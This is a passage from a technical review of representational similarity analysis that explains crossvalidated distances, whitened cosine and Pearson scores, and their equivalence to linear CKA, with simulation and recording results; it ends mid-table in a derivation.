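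Walther, Nili and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, compared several measures in simulations and four fMRI datasets. Classification accuracy, the share of trials in which a classifier tells two stimuli apart, was substantially less reliable than continuous distances. It reduces each trial to right or wrong, and it gets worse when all the patterns shift between runs. Rescaling the voxels to even out their noise made every measure more reliable. The researchers preferred the crossvalidated Mahalanobis distance, which uses this rescaling and multiplies pattern differences measured in separate runs.

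### The price in variance

Crossvalidation uses M(M−1) products instead of M², so it averages out less of the noise. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, derived how much the estimates vary. For normally distributed noise that is independent across channels, the variances of the ordinary and the crossvalidated distance are

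$$\mathrm{var}(\hat d) = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{4d\,\xi}{M} + \frac{2\xi^2}{M^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{var}(\tilde d) = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{4d\,\xi}{M} + \frac{2\xi^2}{M(M-1)}\right).$$

The term with d comes from signal multiplying noise and is the same for both estimates. The term with ξ² comes from noise multiplying noise and is larger for the crossvalidated distance by the factor M/(M−1), which is 2 with two repetitions and about 1.14 with eight. Crossvalidation increases the variance of large distances by a smaller proportion, because the term with d makes up more of their variance.

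For example, with 50 voxels, two repetitions, ξ = 2 and a true distance of zero, the ordinary distance averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the crossvalidated distance averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The crossvalidated value is a far better estimate of this one distance. But if all pairs shared the bias of 1, a Pearson correlation would remove it, and only the crossvalidated distance's higher variance would matter.

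To recover some of the lost precision, Caplette and Lippé proposed adding the distances between x and y within each half of the data to the first fraction in the formula above, so that it averages four distances instead of two. This made the distances slightly more reliable across sessions in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and brought them closer to the true values in simulations. The method requires noise to be independent between stimuli within each half, which they expect when the order of stimuli is random. If two stimuli share noise with covariance c, the expected value is d − c. When all stimuli are equally noisy, the bias then varies between pairs as much as it does for ordinary distances computed from the average of the two halves. The modification is therefore unsafe for designs like the one Cai and colleagues examined.

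### Four stimuli and two models

The lower bias is worth the higher variance if it helps investigators pick the right model more often. Diedrichsen and colleagues later simulated experiments with four stimuli and 50 voxels to compare the Pearson correlation on ordinary distances with the plain cosine on crossvalidated distances. They varied the number of repetitions from 2 to 12 but kept the total noise after averaging constant.

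In the first simulation, model 1 grouped stimulus 1 with 2 and stimulus 3 with 4, while model 2 grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The noise had a correlation of 0.15 between neighboring stimuli (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4), as can happen when an fMRI experiment presents stimuli in a fixed order. The data contained no signal, so an unbiased comparison would favor each model equally often. The Pearson correlation favored model 1 in 76.8% of the simulated datasets. With crossvalidated distances and the cosine, each model was favored in exactly 50%.

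The formula for the bias ξ explains the preference for model 1. If the noise variance is 1 for every stimulus, ξ is 1.7 for neighbors and 2 for all other pairs. Model 1 groups together two pairs of neighbors, while the pairs model 2 groups together are not neighbors. These biases therefore have a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the distances model 1 predicts and −0.71 with those model 2 predicts. Random variation in the distances hides this pattern in some datasets, but a weak noise correlation was enough to determine the outcome of most comparisons.

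The researchers then generated data from each model in turn and counted correct choices. They also varied the noise and the models:

| Models and noise | Pearson, ordinary distances | Cosine, crossvalidated distances |
|---|---|---|
| Different groupings, noise correlated between neighbors | 65.1% correct on average, regardless of the number of repetitions | less accurate with 2 repetitions, more accurate with more than 2 |
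| Different groupings, independent noise | always more accurate | gap narrows with more repetitions |
| Same grouping, different ratio of distances, independent noise | at chance | able to tell the models apart |
| Different groupings and different sizes relative to zero, independent noise | less accurate with many repetitions | slightly more accurate with many repetitions |

Models that differ only in their groupings contain the same set of distances in a different arrangement, so the cosine and the Pearson correlation would always choose the same model given the same data. The difference in the first two rows therefore comes entirely from the distance estimates. Ordinary distances have lower variance, so they perform better when the noise is independent. When the noise is correlated, dividing the data more finely does not remove their bias, but it does reduce the variance of the crossvalidated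 distances.

### What a meaningful zero adds

The choice of score also matters when models differ only in the ratio of their distances. Suppose one model predicts a distance of 1 within categories and 2 between them, and another predicts 1 and 4. Subtracting the mean and rescaling makes the two lists of distances identical, so any dataset has the same Pearson correlation with both. Rank correlations can't distinguish them either, even though the models make different predictions about how strongly the region separates categories relative to individual items.

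Ordinary distances can't answer such questions, because noise in the data biases each distance by an unknown amount. Crossvalidated distances are on a ratio scale, where zero means the two patterns differ only by noise. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* had already suggested that this scale might help distinguish models, and the simulations with different ratios confirmed it.

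The cosine also has a simple justification here. For a given list of crossvalidated distances $\tilde{d}$, every model's cosine has the same length $\lVert \tilde{d}\rVert$ in its denominator. The choice between models therefore depends only on

$$\frac{\tilde{d}^\top m}{\lVert m\rVert},$$

where m is the list of distances that a model predicts. This expression is linear in the data, so its average over the noise is the value for the true distances. That value is largest when m is proportional to the true distances, so the correct model scores highest on average. With ordinary distances, the best-scoring list would instead be proportional to the true distances plus their biases.

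Noise still affects the cosine. It increases the average squared length of $\tilde{d}$, which tends to pull the cosine of a good model below 1. One brain region may therefore score lower than another only because its data are noisier.

### When the older choices remain sensible

If a model predicts only which distances are larger, a rank correlation is still appropriate, and it can use crossvalidated distances when the noise may be unequal. For models that predict the sizes of the distances, the Pearson correlation on ordinary distances is reasonable if the noise is independent and equal across stimuli, there are few repetitions, and the models don't differ in the distance ratios they predict. Diedrichsen and colleagues still expect crossvalidation's protection against unequal noise to be worth the extra variance in most cases, especially with many repetitions. That seems right for fMRI,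 where it is hard to be sure that the noise is equal. Neither correlation accounts for the correlated errors of distances that share a stimulus.

Crossvalidation requires independent repetitions. For data from a single run, Cai and colleagues developed Bayesian RSA, which estimates the similarities directly from the scanner's time series while modeling the noise. In their simulations, it performed better than correlations between runs when the signal was weak. When the signal was strong, correlations between runs did better after the researchers rescaled the voxels to even out the noise. Bayesian RSA reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Correlations between runs are also biased, because noise inflates the standard deviations in their denominators. The researchers did not test the crossvalidated Mahalanobis distance, but considered it a good alternative when a study has several runs.

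Most artificial networks produce the same activations each time they process the same image, so their distances contain no measurement noise, and a distance of zero already means that two images produce identical activations. In a comparison between a network and a brain, only the brain's distances need crossvalidation. Two such networks can be compared by the cosine of their uncrossvalidated distances, although using few stimuli can inflate some similarity scores even without measurement noise.

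## 2020 to 2023: Whitening the errors of a dissimilarity matrix

Crossvalidation makes each distance correct on average, but the errors of different distances remain correlated. The distances from stimulus 1 to stimuli 2 and 3, for example, both depend on the measured response to stimulus 1. If noise pushes that response away from the others, both distances come out too large. The plain cosine and the Pearson correlation count the two distances as independent evidence. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe both scores as adequate when the entries of a vector are independent, which the entries of an RDM are not. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculated how the errors are correlated and used the result to correct both scores.

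### Shared stimuli, shared noise

Suppose all K stimuli evoke the same true response, and the noise in each measured response has variance 1 and is independent of the noise in the others. In a single channel, the measured difference between stimuli 1 and 2 is $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$, which has variance 2. Its covariance with $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_3$ is 1, because only $\varepsilon_1$ appears in both, and its covariance with $\varepsilon_3 - \varepsilon_4$ is 0.

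Turning differences into distances squares these numbers. A crossvalidated distance multiplies differences from separate repetitions, so the covariance of two such products is the covariance of the differences in one repetition times the covariance in the other. For ordinary distances the covariance is also proportional to the square, provided the noise is normally distributed. Apart from a constant factor, the covariance matrix V of the distance errors therefore has the entries

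$$V_{(ij),(kl)} = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if the two pairs are the same,}\\ 1 & \text{if they share one stimulus,}\\ 0 & \text{if they share none.}\end{cases}$$

The errors of two distances that share a stimulus thus correlate at 1/4. The correlation is always positive because squaring removes the sign. For example, $\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3$ have a covariance of −1, but the errors of the two distances still tend to rise together.

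The same reasoning covers noise that is unequal or correlated between stimuli. If $c_{ij}$ is the covariance between the noise in the responses to stimuli i and j, then

$$V_{(ij),(kl)} = (c_{ik} + c_{jl} - c_{il} - c_{jk})^2 .$$

For instance, discarding half the trials for stimulus 1 doubles its noise variance. The variance of its distances to other stimuli then rises from 4 to 9, and the correlation between any two of those distances rises from 0.25 to 0.44 (4/9). In fMRI, the regression that separates the responses also estimates these covariances reasonably well.

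### Why weak correlations matter in a large RDM

The correlation of 0.25 affects a smaller share of the RDM as stimuli are added. Each distance shares a stimulus with 6 of the 9 others when there are 5 stimuli, but with only 76 of the 779 others when there are 40. These weak correlations are still numerous enough to add up when a whole set of distances moves together. The eigenvalues of V measure this combined effect. Each eigenvector is a pattern of change across the RDM, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the errors along that pattern.

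To find them, let $s_i$ be the sum of all the distances that involve stimulus i. Multiplying a vector of distances by V gives, for each pair,

$$(Vd)_{ij} = 4d_{ij} + (s_i - d_{ij}) + (s_j - d_{ij}) = 2d_{ij} + s_i + s_j .$$

If every distance is 1, each $s_i$ is K − 1, so the result is 2 + 2(K − 1) = 2K for every pair. The pattern in which all distances rise by the same amount is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2K.

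Suppose some stimuli move away from the rest while others move closer, leaving the average distance unchanged. This pattern has the form $d_{ij} = a_i + a_j$, where the $a_i$ sum to zero. Each total is then $s_i = (K-2)a_i$, and multiplying by V gives $K(a_i + a_j)$, so the eigenvalue is K. There are K − 1 independent patterns of this kind.

In every remaining pattern, all the totals $s_i$ are zero, so V doubles the pattern. Requiring K totals to be zero removes K of the K(K−1)/2 dimensions, leaving K(K−3)/2.

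| Pattern of change | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns | With 40 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances rise or fall together | 2K | 1 | eigenvalue 80, 1 pattern |
| Individual stimuli move away from or toward the rest | K | K − 1 | eigenvalue 40, 39 patterns |
| Distances change but each stimulus's total does not | 2 | K(K−3)/2 | eigenvalue 2, 740 patterns |

The counts add up to K(K−1)/2, the number of distances. Diedrichsen and colleagues give the last count as K(K−3), which can't be right because 5 stimuli would then have 15 patterns in total but only 10 distances. Their eigenvalues (K, K/2 and 1) are half as large as these, but that only rescales V and doesn't affect the scores.

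With 40 stimuli, the errors have 40 times as much variance along the overall mean as along most other patterns. The average of all 780 distances is as uncertain as an average of 39 independent ones.

### The whitened cosine and the whitened Pearson correlation

Whitening multiplies both RDM vectors by $V^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of V. This divides each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue, after which the errors are uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. The whitened cosine is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors:

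$$\cos_V(d, m) = \frac{d^\top V^{-1} m}{\sqrt{d^\top V^{-1} d}\;\sqrt{m^\top V^{-1} m}} .$$

When d contains crossvalidated distances, this is the whitened unbiased cosine (WUC). The whitened Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting the mean distance from each vector. Like the unwhitened Pearson correlation, it suits distances that are not crossvalidated, if their noise bias is the same for every pair.

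The numerator is easier to interpret when each RDM is split into its overall mean, the part due to individual stimuli, and the rest. Writing these parts as $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ gives

$$d^\top V^{-1} m = \frac{d_0^\top m_0}{2K} + \frac{d_1^\top m_1}{K} + \frac{d_2^\top m_2}{2} .$$

Whitening gives the least weight to the average distance and twice that weight to how far each stimulus stands apart from the rest. Finer structure, such as which stimuli form a group, gets K/2 times the weight given to how far each stimulus stands apart, where K is the number of stimuli. With 40 stimuli, the factor is 20. The whitened Pearson correlation removes the average distance and keeps the other two weights.

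A small example shows how this can change a decision. Suppose four stimuli truly form two groups, with stimuli 1 and 2 in one and stimuli 3 and 4 in the other. The true distance is 1 between stimuli in the same group and 4 between stimuli in different groups. Noise in the response to stimulus 1 adds 3 to its distance from each other stimulus. A rival model predicts that stimulus 1 differs from the other three, which are similar to each other.

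| Pair | Measured distance | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both plain scores choose the rival, and both whitened scores choose the true model:

| Score | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.91 | 0.87 |
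| Pearson correlation | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Whitened Pearson correlation | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Three large distances raise the rival's plain scores, but all three come from one error. Whitening gives this pattern less weight because noise easily produces it, but doesn't test whether stimulus 1 really differs from the others. It would therefore also reduce the weight of the evidence if the rival were correct.

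Some choices between models don't depend on whitening. In the earlier four-stimulus simulation, one model grouped stimulus 1 with 2 and the other grouped 1 with 3. Each stimulus had the same total distance in both models, so the models differed only in patterns with eigenvalue 2. In such cases, the model with the higher plain cosine always has the higher whitened cosine too.

For systems A and B of the running example, all three pairs of distances share a stimulus, so V has 4 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. The distances sum to 6 in A and 18 in B, and the sum of their products is 18. Inverting V gives

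$$d_A^\top V^{-1} d_B = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(18 - \tfrac{6 \times 18}{6}\right) = 0 .$$

The whitened cosine is therefore 0, between the plain cosine of 1/3 and the Pearson correlation of −1. It matches the zero correlation between the two units' responses because the whitened cosine equals linear CKA. The whitened Pearson correlation remains −1, since with three stimuli every pattern left after subtracting the mean has the same eigenvalue.

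### Why V ignores the true distances

The calculation of V began by assuming that all true distances are zero, which no one who compares models believes. The full covariance of two crossvalidated distances has another term. Let $\xi$ be the covariance between the two measured pattern differences in one channel and one repetition, and let $\Delta$ be the inner product of the two true differences, divided by the number of channels P. With M repetitions and independent channels, the covariance is

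$$\frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{4\,\Delta\,\xi}{M} + \frac{2\,\xi^2}{M(M-1)}\right).$$

The first term depends on the true responses, which the experiment is meant to estimate. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte had earlier proposed estimating the term from the data, but this requires repeated rounds of estimation, each inverting a matrix with one row per distance. For 92 images, that matrix has more than 17 million entries. In fMRI, the spatial structure of the signal is also hard to separate from that of the noise.

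Setting the true distances to zero removes the first term, and what remains depends only on the noise covariance between stimuli. Correlated noise between voxels multiplies all of V by the same constant, which cancels in the cosine. Researchers can therefore use a single V for every model and brain region, as long as the noise covariance between stimuli is the same. If the noise is independent and equal, V does not need to be inverted. According to its documentation, rsatoolbox uses the equivalence with CKA to compute the whitened scores faster.

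The simplification ignores that large distances are noisier than small ones. With eight repetitions and ξ = 2, a true distance of 1 has eight times the variance of a true distance of 0, but V treats the two as equally reliable.

For crossvalidated distances, an inaccurate V makes the comparison less sensitive but does not favor the wrong model on average. The plain cosine uses the identity matrix in place of V, and the earlier argument that the correct model scores highest on average under the plain cosine also works for any other positive definite matrix.

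V can also help fit a model with adjustable parameters, such as one that weights the layers of a neural network. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend choosing the parameters that minimize $(d-m)^\top V^{-1}(d-m)$, which is ordinary least squares applied to whitened distances.

### Three fMRI designs and a benchmark

To find out how much whitening helps, Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data for three published fMRI designs:

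- five single-finger movements in motor cortex, with one model based on how people use their hands in everyday life and another on muscle activity (the RDMs of the two models correlate at 0.85);
- 31 combinations of fingers, like chords on a piano, with the same two kinds of model;
- 92 images of animate and inanimate objects in inferior temporal cortex, with each layer of a deep neural network as a model.

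Every simulated experiment had 8 runs and 160 voxels. The researchers generated 3,000 datasets from each model at each signal strength and counted how often each score ranked the model that had generated the data above an alternative, which would happen half the time by chance.

The benchmark was pattern component modeling, which calculates how probable the measured responses are under each model if signal and noise are both normally distributed. The simulated data met these assumptions, so choosing the model with the higher likelihood is the best possible procedure. A score that does worse than this benchmark therefore leaves some of the information in the data unused.

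The plain Pearson correlation and plain cosine fell clearly short of the benchmark in all three designs. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte had found a loss of 3 to 12% of correct decisions in earlier simulations. Whitening improved both scores substantially and in many cases brought them close to the benchmark. The researchers concluded that most of the loss came from treating the distances as uncorrelated, and little from treating them as equally variable. This supports leaving the true distances out of V, at least over the tested range, from no signal to a signal strong enough for reasonably high accuracy.

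Pattern component modeling, the benchmark, loses its advantage when its assumptions fail. Another simulation of the 31-movement design used a cube of 216 voxels with noise correlated between neighbors. At the highest level of correlation, the cube was statistically equivalent to about 15 independent voxels, and the whitened Pearson correlation chose correctly in 64.3% of cases, compared with 62.4% for pattern component modeling. A wrong estimate of the noise covariance between stimuli also biases the likelihood calculation, much as it biases ordinary distances. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore suggest that the WUC may be the better choice when that covariance is very uncertain.

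### From 5 conditions to 40 with the same data

The benefit of whitening seemed to grow with the number of stimuli, but the three designs also differed in their models. To isolate the effect of the number of stimuli, the researchers simulated the five-finger experiment with 32 repetitions. They then treated the odd-numbered and even-numbered repetitions of each condition as separate conditions, which turned 5 conditions with 32 repetitions into 10 conditions with 16. Splitting the repetitions twice more produced 40 conditions with 4 repetitions each.

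Relabeling adds no information, and the accuracy of pattern component modeling stayed roughly constant. The advantage of the WUC over the plain cosine grew with each round, as expected, because the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is K, which rose from 5 to 40. The 40 conditions were only five movements, each appearing eight times, so the test is better evidence that the advantage grows with K than of how large it would be with 40 different stimuli.

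The advantage also grew with the number of conditions when the noise was moderately skewed or had moderately heavy tails. For crossvalidated distances, this is because they never multiply a repetition by itself, so the covariance of their errors depends only on the variances and covariances of the noise. For the firing rates of neurons, the variance increases with the rate, so the researchers recommend taking the square root of the rates before computing distances, which makes the variance approximately constant.

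### Whitened, plain and rank scores side by side

Diedrichsen and colleagues did not include rank correlations in these tests. Schütt and colleagues did, in the simulations with network layers that led them to recommend rho-a. Instead of counting correct choices, they measured how far apart the models' average scores were relative to the random variation in each score:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the average scores across models}}{\text{average variance of each model's score across simulated experiments}} .$$

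A higher ratio makes the models easier to tell apart. The random variation came from measurement noise and, in some simulations, from drawing new subjects, new images or both.

The scores ranked as follows, from most to least sensitive:

1. the whitened cosine;
2. the whitened Pearson correlation;
3. the rank correlations, which matched or slightly exceeded the plain scores;
4. the plain cosine and the plain Pearson correlation.

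The plain scores did no better than ranks, which is surprising because ranks discard the sizes of the distances. This may be because ranking limits the influence of the largest distances, which also have the largest errors. The result weakens the case for the plain Pearson correlation in particular, since it requires stronger assumptions than rho-a but was no more sensitive here. Someone willing to make those assumptions gains more from a whitened score.

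Results on real recordings were less uniform. Schütt and colleagues drew random subsets from calcium-imaging data, which uses fluorescence to measure the activity of individual neurons, and tried to identify which of six visual areas in the mouse each subset came from. The full dataset had 174 sessions from 91 mice that viewed 118 natural scenes. On average, the whitened scores distinguished the areas better than the plain ones, and the cosine did better than the Pearson correlation. For some areas, however, a plain score was slightly more sensitive.

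The mouse data show that whitening can make inference worse, contrary to Diedrichsen and colleagues' earlier claim that it never does. V describes measurement noise when the true distances are zero, but scores in a real study also vary because animals differ and because the experiment uses only a sample of possible scenes. These other sources of variation may not follow the same pattern as the noise. Whitening still seems the better default for models that predict the sizes of distances, since it performed better on average in both the simulations and the recordings.

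### Why a WUC close to 1 can mean little

A Pearson correlation of 0 means that a model's predicted distances have no linear relationship to the measured distances. The WUC has no such reference point, because it doesn't subtract the average distance. Nearly all models and brain regions distinguish most stimuli, so their RDMs have positive averages, which alone can produce a high WUC. Diedrichsen and colleagues report that most models have WUC values well above their Pearson correlations and often close to 1.

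They also state, correctly, that the expected WUC is zero only if no feature of the model linearly predicts any of the measured responses. Their previous sentence gives a different condition, that the model predicts a distance of zero for every pair that truly differs. That condition holds for the plain cosine, where positive distances can't cancel, but not for the whitened cosine. In the running example, A and B both separate stimulus 3 from the other two, yet their whitened cosine is 0. Few serious models fail to predict any of the responses, so scoring above zero is too low a standard.

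A more useful baseline is the score of a model that predicts the same distance for every pair. Let e be the vector with a 1 for each pair. It is the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2K, so $V^{-1}e = e/(2K)$. Since e has K(K−1)/2 entries,

$$e^\top V^{-1} e = \frac{K(K-1)/2}{2K} = \frac{K-1}{4} .$$

The squared distances in d sum to K times the trace of G, the sum of the diagonal entries of the centered Gram matrix. Therefore

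$$d^\top V^{-1} e = \frac{K\,\mathrm{tr}(G)}{2K} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G)}{2} .$$

The last ingredient is $d^\top V^{-1} d = \mathrm{tr}(G^2)$, which is part of the identity with linear CKA. In system A, for example, both sides are 4. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\cos_V(d, e) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G)/2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G^2)\,(K-1)/4}} = \sqrt{\frac{R}{K-1}}, \qquad R = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(G^2)} .$$

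R is the effective number of dimensions of the representation. If the responses vary equally along r perpendicular directions and not at all along others, R equals r. If a few directions dominate, R is close to their number. R can't exceed K − 1, and reaches that value only when all the distances are equal.

The equal-distance model contains no information about which stimuli are similar, yet it scores √(25/100) = 0.5 with 101 stimuli and R = 25, and √(3/4) ≈ 0.87 with five stimuli and R = 3. A WUC of 0.9 would be far above this baseline in the first experiment and barely above it in the second. Scores from experiments with different numbers of stimuli are therefore not directly comparable, even without noise.

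Noise lowers the WUC, as it does the plain cosine, because it inflates a denominator shared by all models scored on the same data. Comparing a model with the equal-distance model on the same data therefore avoids the problem, but the problem remains if the baseline is calculated from a noise-free G, because noise has not lowered that baseline.

### The baseline in a study of paralysis

Guan, Aflalo and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, used the equal-distance model as both a baseline and a hypothesis. They recorded from an electrode array in the posterior parietal cortex of a woman who had been unable to move or feel her hands for about ten years. In each of ten sessions, she attempted to press with one finger at a time, and a computer identified the finger from the activity of roughly 96 neurons with 86% accuracy.

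The researchers wanted to know whether her brain still organized finger movements the way an able-bodied person's does. They modeled that organization with the average RDM from fMRI scans of able-bodied people pressing with their fingers, measured at the same location in the brain. Alternatively, the movements might have lost their structure after the injury, or practice with the device might have made them equally distinct to avoid confusion between fingers. Both possibilities predict equal distances between all pairs of fingers.

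Guan and colleagues computed crossvalidated distances for each session and compared them with both models using the WUC. The able-bodied model scored significantly higher than the equal-distance model (p = 5.7 × 10⁻⁵). The whitened Pearson correlation supported the same conclusion. It can't be computed for the equal-distance model, because subtracting that model's mean leaves only zeros, so a correlation of 0 serves as the reference.

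The test resampled the ten sessions, so the small p-value applies only to the stability of this woman's finger representation, not to other people with paralysis. The average RDM from able-bodied people's motor cortex fit her data even better than the average RDM from the region where her electrodes were, and came close to the noise ceiling.

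## 2019 to 2021: Linear CKA and the proof that it is a whitened cosine

Diedrichsen and colleagues designed the whitened cosine for noisy brain recordings. A year earlier, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues had proposed linear CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing artificial networks, where measurement noise plays no part. The two scores are equal when V has the 4, 1, 0 pattern.

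### What a score for networks should ignore

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether networks trained from different random initial weights learn similar representations, and which layers of one network correspond to which layers of another. A score for this purpose should not depend on the order of a layer's units, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. The researchers also wanted the score to stay the same when a layer's responses are rotated, reflected, or all multiplied by one constant.

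Some earlier scores were also unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions more than others. The argument for this was that the next layer can undo any such transformation by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance makes a score useless for wide layers. If two layers have at least as many units as there are stimuli, and the responses are linearly independent, they get the same score as two identical layers.

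With three stimuli and two units, a system's responses form a triangle, and a linear transformation plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other. A score that these operations don't change would therefore treat an equilateral triangle the same as one with two corners almost touching, even though a system with the second triangle barely distinguishes two of the stimuli.

Stretching also affects training. In linear models, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights had similar large principal components, the directions in which the responses vary most. A score that is unaffected by stretching discards this similarity.

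### Two formulas for linear CKA

Let X and Y be the response tables of two systems after subtracting each system's mean response, so that $G_A = XX^\top$ and $G_B = YY^\top$. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two centered Gram matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_A G_B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_A^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_B^2)}} .$$

The trace in the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, just as the plain cosine sums products of matching distances. The score is high when pairs of stimuli that deviate from the mean in similar directions in one system also do so in the other.

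Reordering the product inside the trace gives a formula in terms of units instead of stimuli:

$$\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Y^\top X X^\top Y) = \lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ belongs to one unit from each system and equals K − 1 times the covariance of their responses across the stimuli. Doing the same in the denominator gives

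$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} .$$

If each system has one unit, linear CKA is the squared Pearson correlation between the two units' responses. With any number of units, it lies between 0 and 1, and it can't be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares.

The score gives most weight to the patterns across stimuli that account for most of a system's variance. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $G_A$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ those of $G_B$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. Then

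$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

Suppose each system has two such patterns, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. If the systems share only the larger pattern and all the others are perpendicular, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. If they share only the smaller one, it is 1/82, or about 0.01. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the most strongly correlated combinations of units, weights all patterns equally, so its average squared correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

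### What leaves the score unchanged

Shifting, rotating or reflecting all of a system's responses preserves the distances, which determine G, so linear CKA does not change. Reordering units and reversing their signs are special cases of rotation and reflection. Multiplying all responses by the same nonzero constant, adding units that respond equally to every stimulus, or reordering the stimuli the same way in both systems also leaves linear CKA unchanged.

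Rescaling a single unit generally changes the score. This is unavoidable for a score that is unchanged by rotations but not by stretching, because every invertible linear transformation is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation or reflection. Standardizing each unit before computing CKA therefore changes the geometries being compared.

### Older names for the same number

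Statisticians know linear CKA as the RV coefficient, which Escoufier introduced in 1973. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) explains its rationale, which would apply equally well to RSA: two sets of variables are related if the observations have similar relative positions in both. The review also gives the covariance formula and a version using squared distances. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is also equivalent to Tucker's 1951 congruence coefficient.

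The word "kernel" comes from machine learning, where a kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two stimuli from their response patterns. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a statistic for testing independence, compares two K by K tables of kernel values. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are these tables, its usual estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(L_A, L_B) = \frac{1}{(K-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(L_A H L_B H) .$$

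With inner products as the kernel, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the units of the two systems. It grows when either system's responses grow. To remove this dependence, CKA normalizes HSIC by dividing it by $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(L_A,L_A)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L_B,L_B)}$.

Other kernels give other versions of CKA. A Gaussian kernel, for instance, makes similarity fall off with distance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a narrow Gaussian kernel emphasizes local structure. The proof below applies only to the linear version.

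### Matching the layers of ten networks

To test the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For every layer in one network, they used each score to find the most similar layer in each of the other networks. A match was correct if both layers were at the same depth. They left out the final output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

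| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 80.6 to 99.3%, depending on the kernel's width |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Average squared correlation from CCA | 10.6% |

Linear HSIC is the numerator of linear CKA, up to a constant, so the gap between 22.2% and 99.3% comes entirely from the normalization. Without it, a layer with large responses can look like the best match for many layers.

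Linear CKA's advantage over CCA did not hold for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained ten Transformer encoders, each with 12 sublayers, to translate English into German, and recorded responses at four points within each sublayer. Linear CKA found the correct sublayer 73.6 to 95.6% of the time, depending on the point. The average squared correlation from CCA did so 87.8 to 95.3% of the time and was more accurate at three of the four points. The table above is therefore good evidence of how the scores rank for one kind of image network, but not for networks in general.

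In another experiment, the researchers repeated the layers of an image network eight times, which made it less accurate. Linear CKA showed that more than half of the deeper network's layers were very similar to its last one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's responses. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers were adding little.

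Finding the layer at the same depth doesn't guarantee that one network could use the other's responses. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested whether it could by feeding the responses of one trained network into the upper layers of another through a single linear layer with an added constant. Many of the combined networks performed almost as well as the originals, but combinations that performed well could differ in CKA. These results suggest that CKA, which describes how similar two geometries are, is a poor substitute for measuring performance.

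### From Gram matrices to distances

Kornblith and colleagues knew the RSA literature and described their method as a comparison of representational similarity matrices. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, a 2021 paper on distances between networks, also discusses RSA and CKA as different ways to compare K by K tables. Diedrichsen and colleagues showed that comparing distances by whitened cosine gives exactly the same number as linear CKA.

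The proof starts with the formula that turns inner products into a distance. Since G is symmetric, it can be written as

$$d_{ij} = G_{ii} + G_{jj} - G_{ij} - G_{ji} .$$

Each distance is thus a sum of four entries of G, two of them with a minus sign. Let vec(G) be the K² entries of G in a single column. There is then a matrix T, with one row per pair of stimuli, such that

$$d = T\,\mathrm{vec}(G) .$$

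With three stimuli, T has three rows and nine columns:

| Pair | $G_{11}$ | $G_{12}$ | $G_{13}$ | $G_{21}$ | $G_{22}$ | $G_{23}$ | $G_{31}$ | $G_{32}$ | $G_{33}$ |
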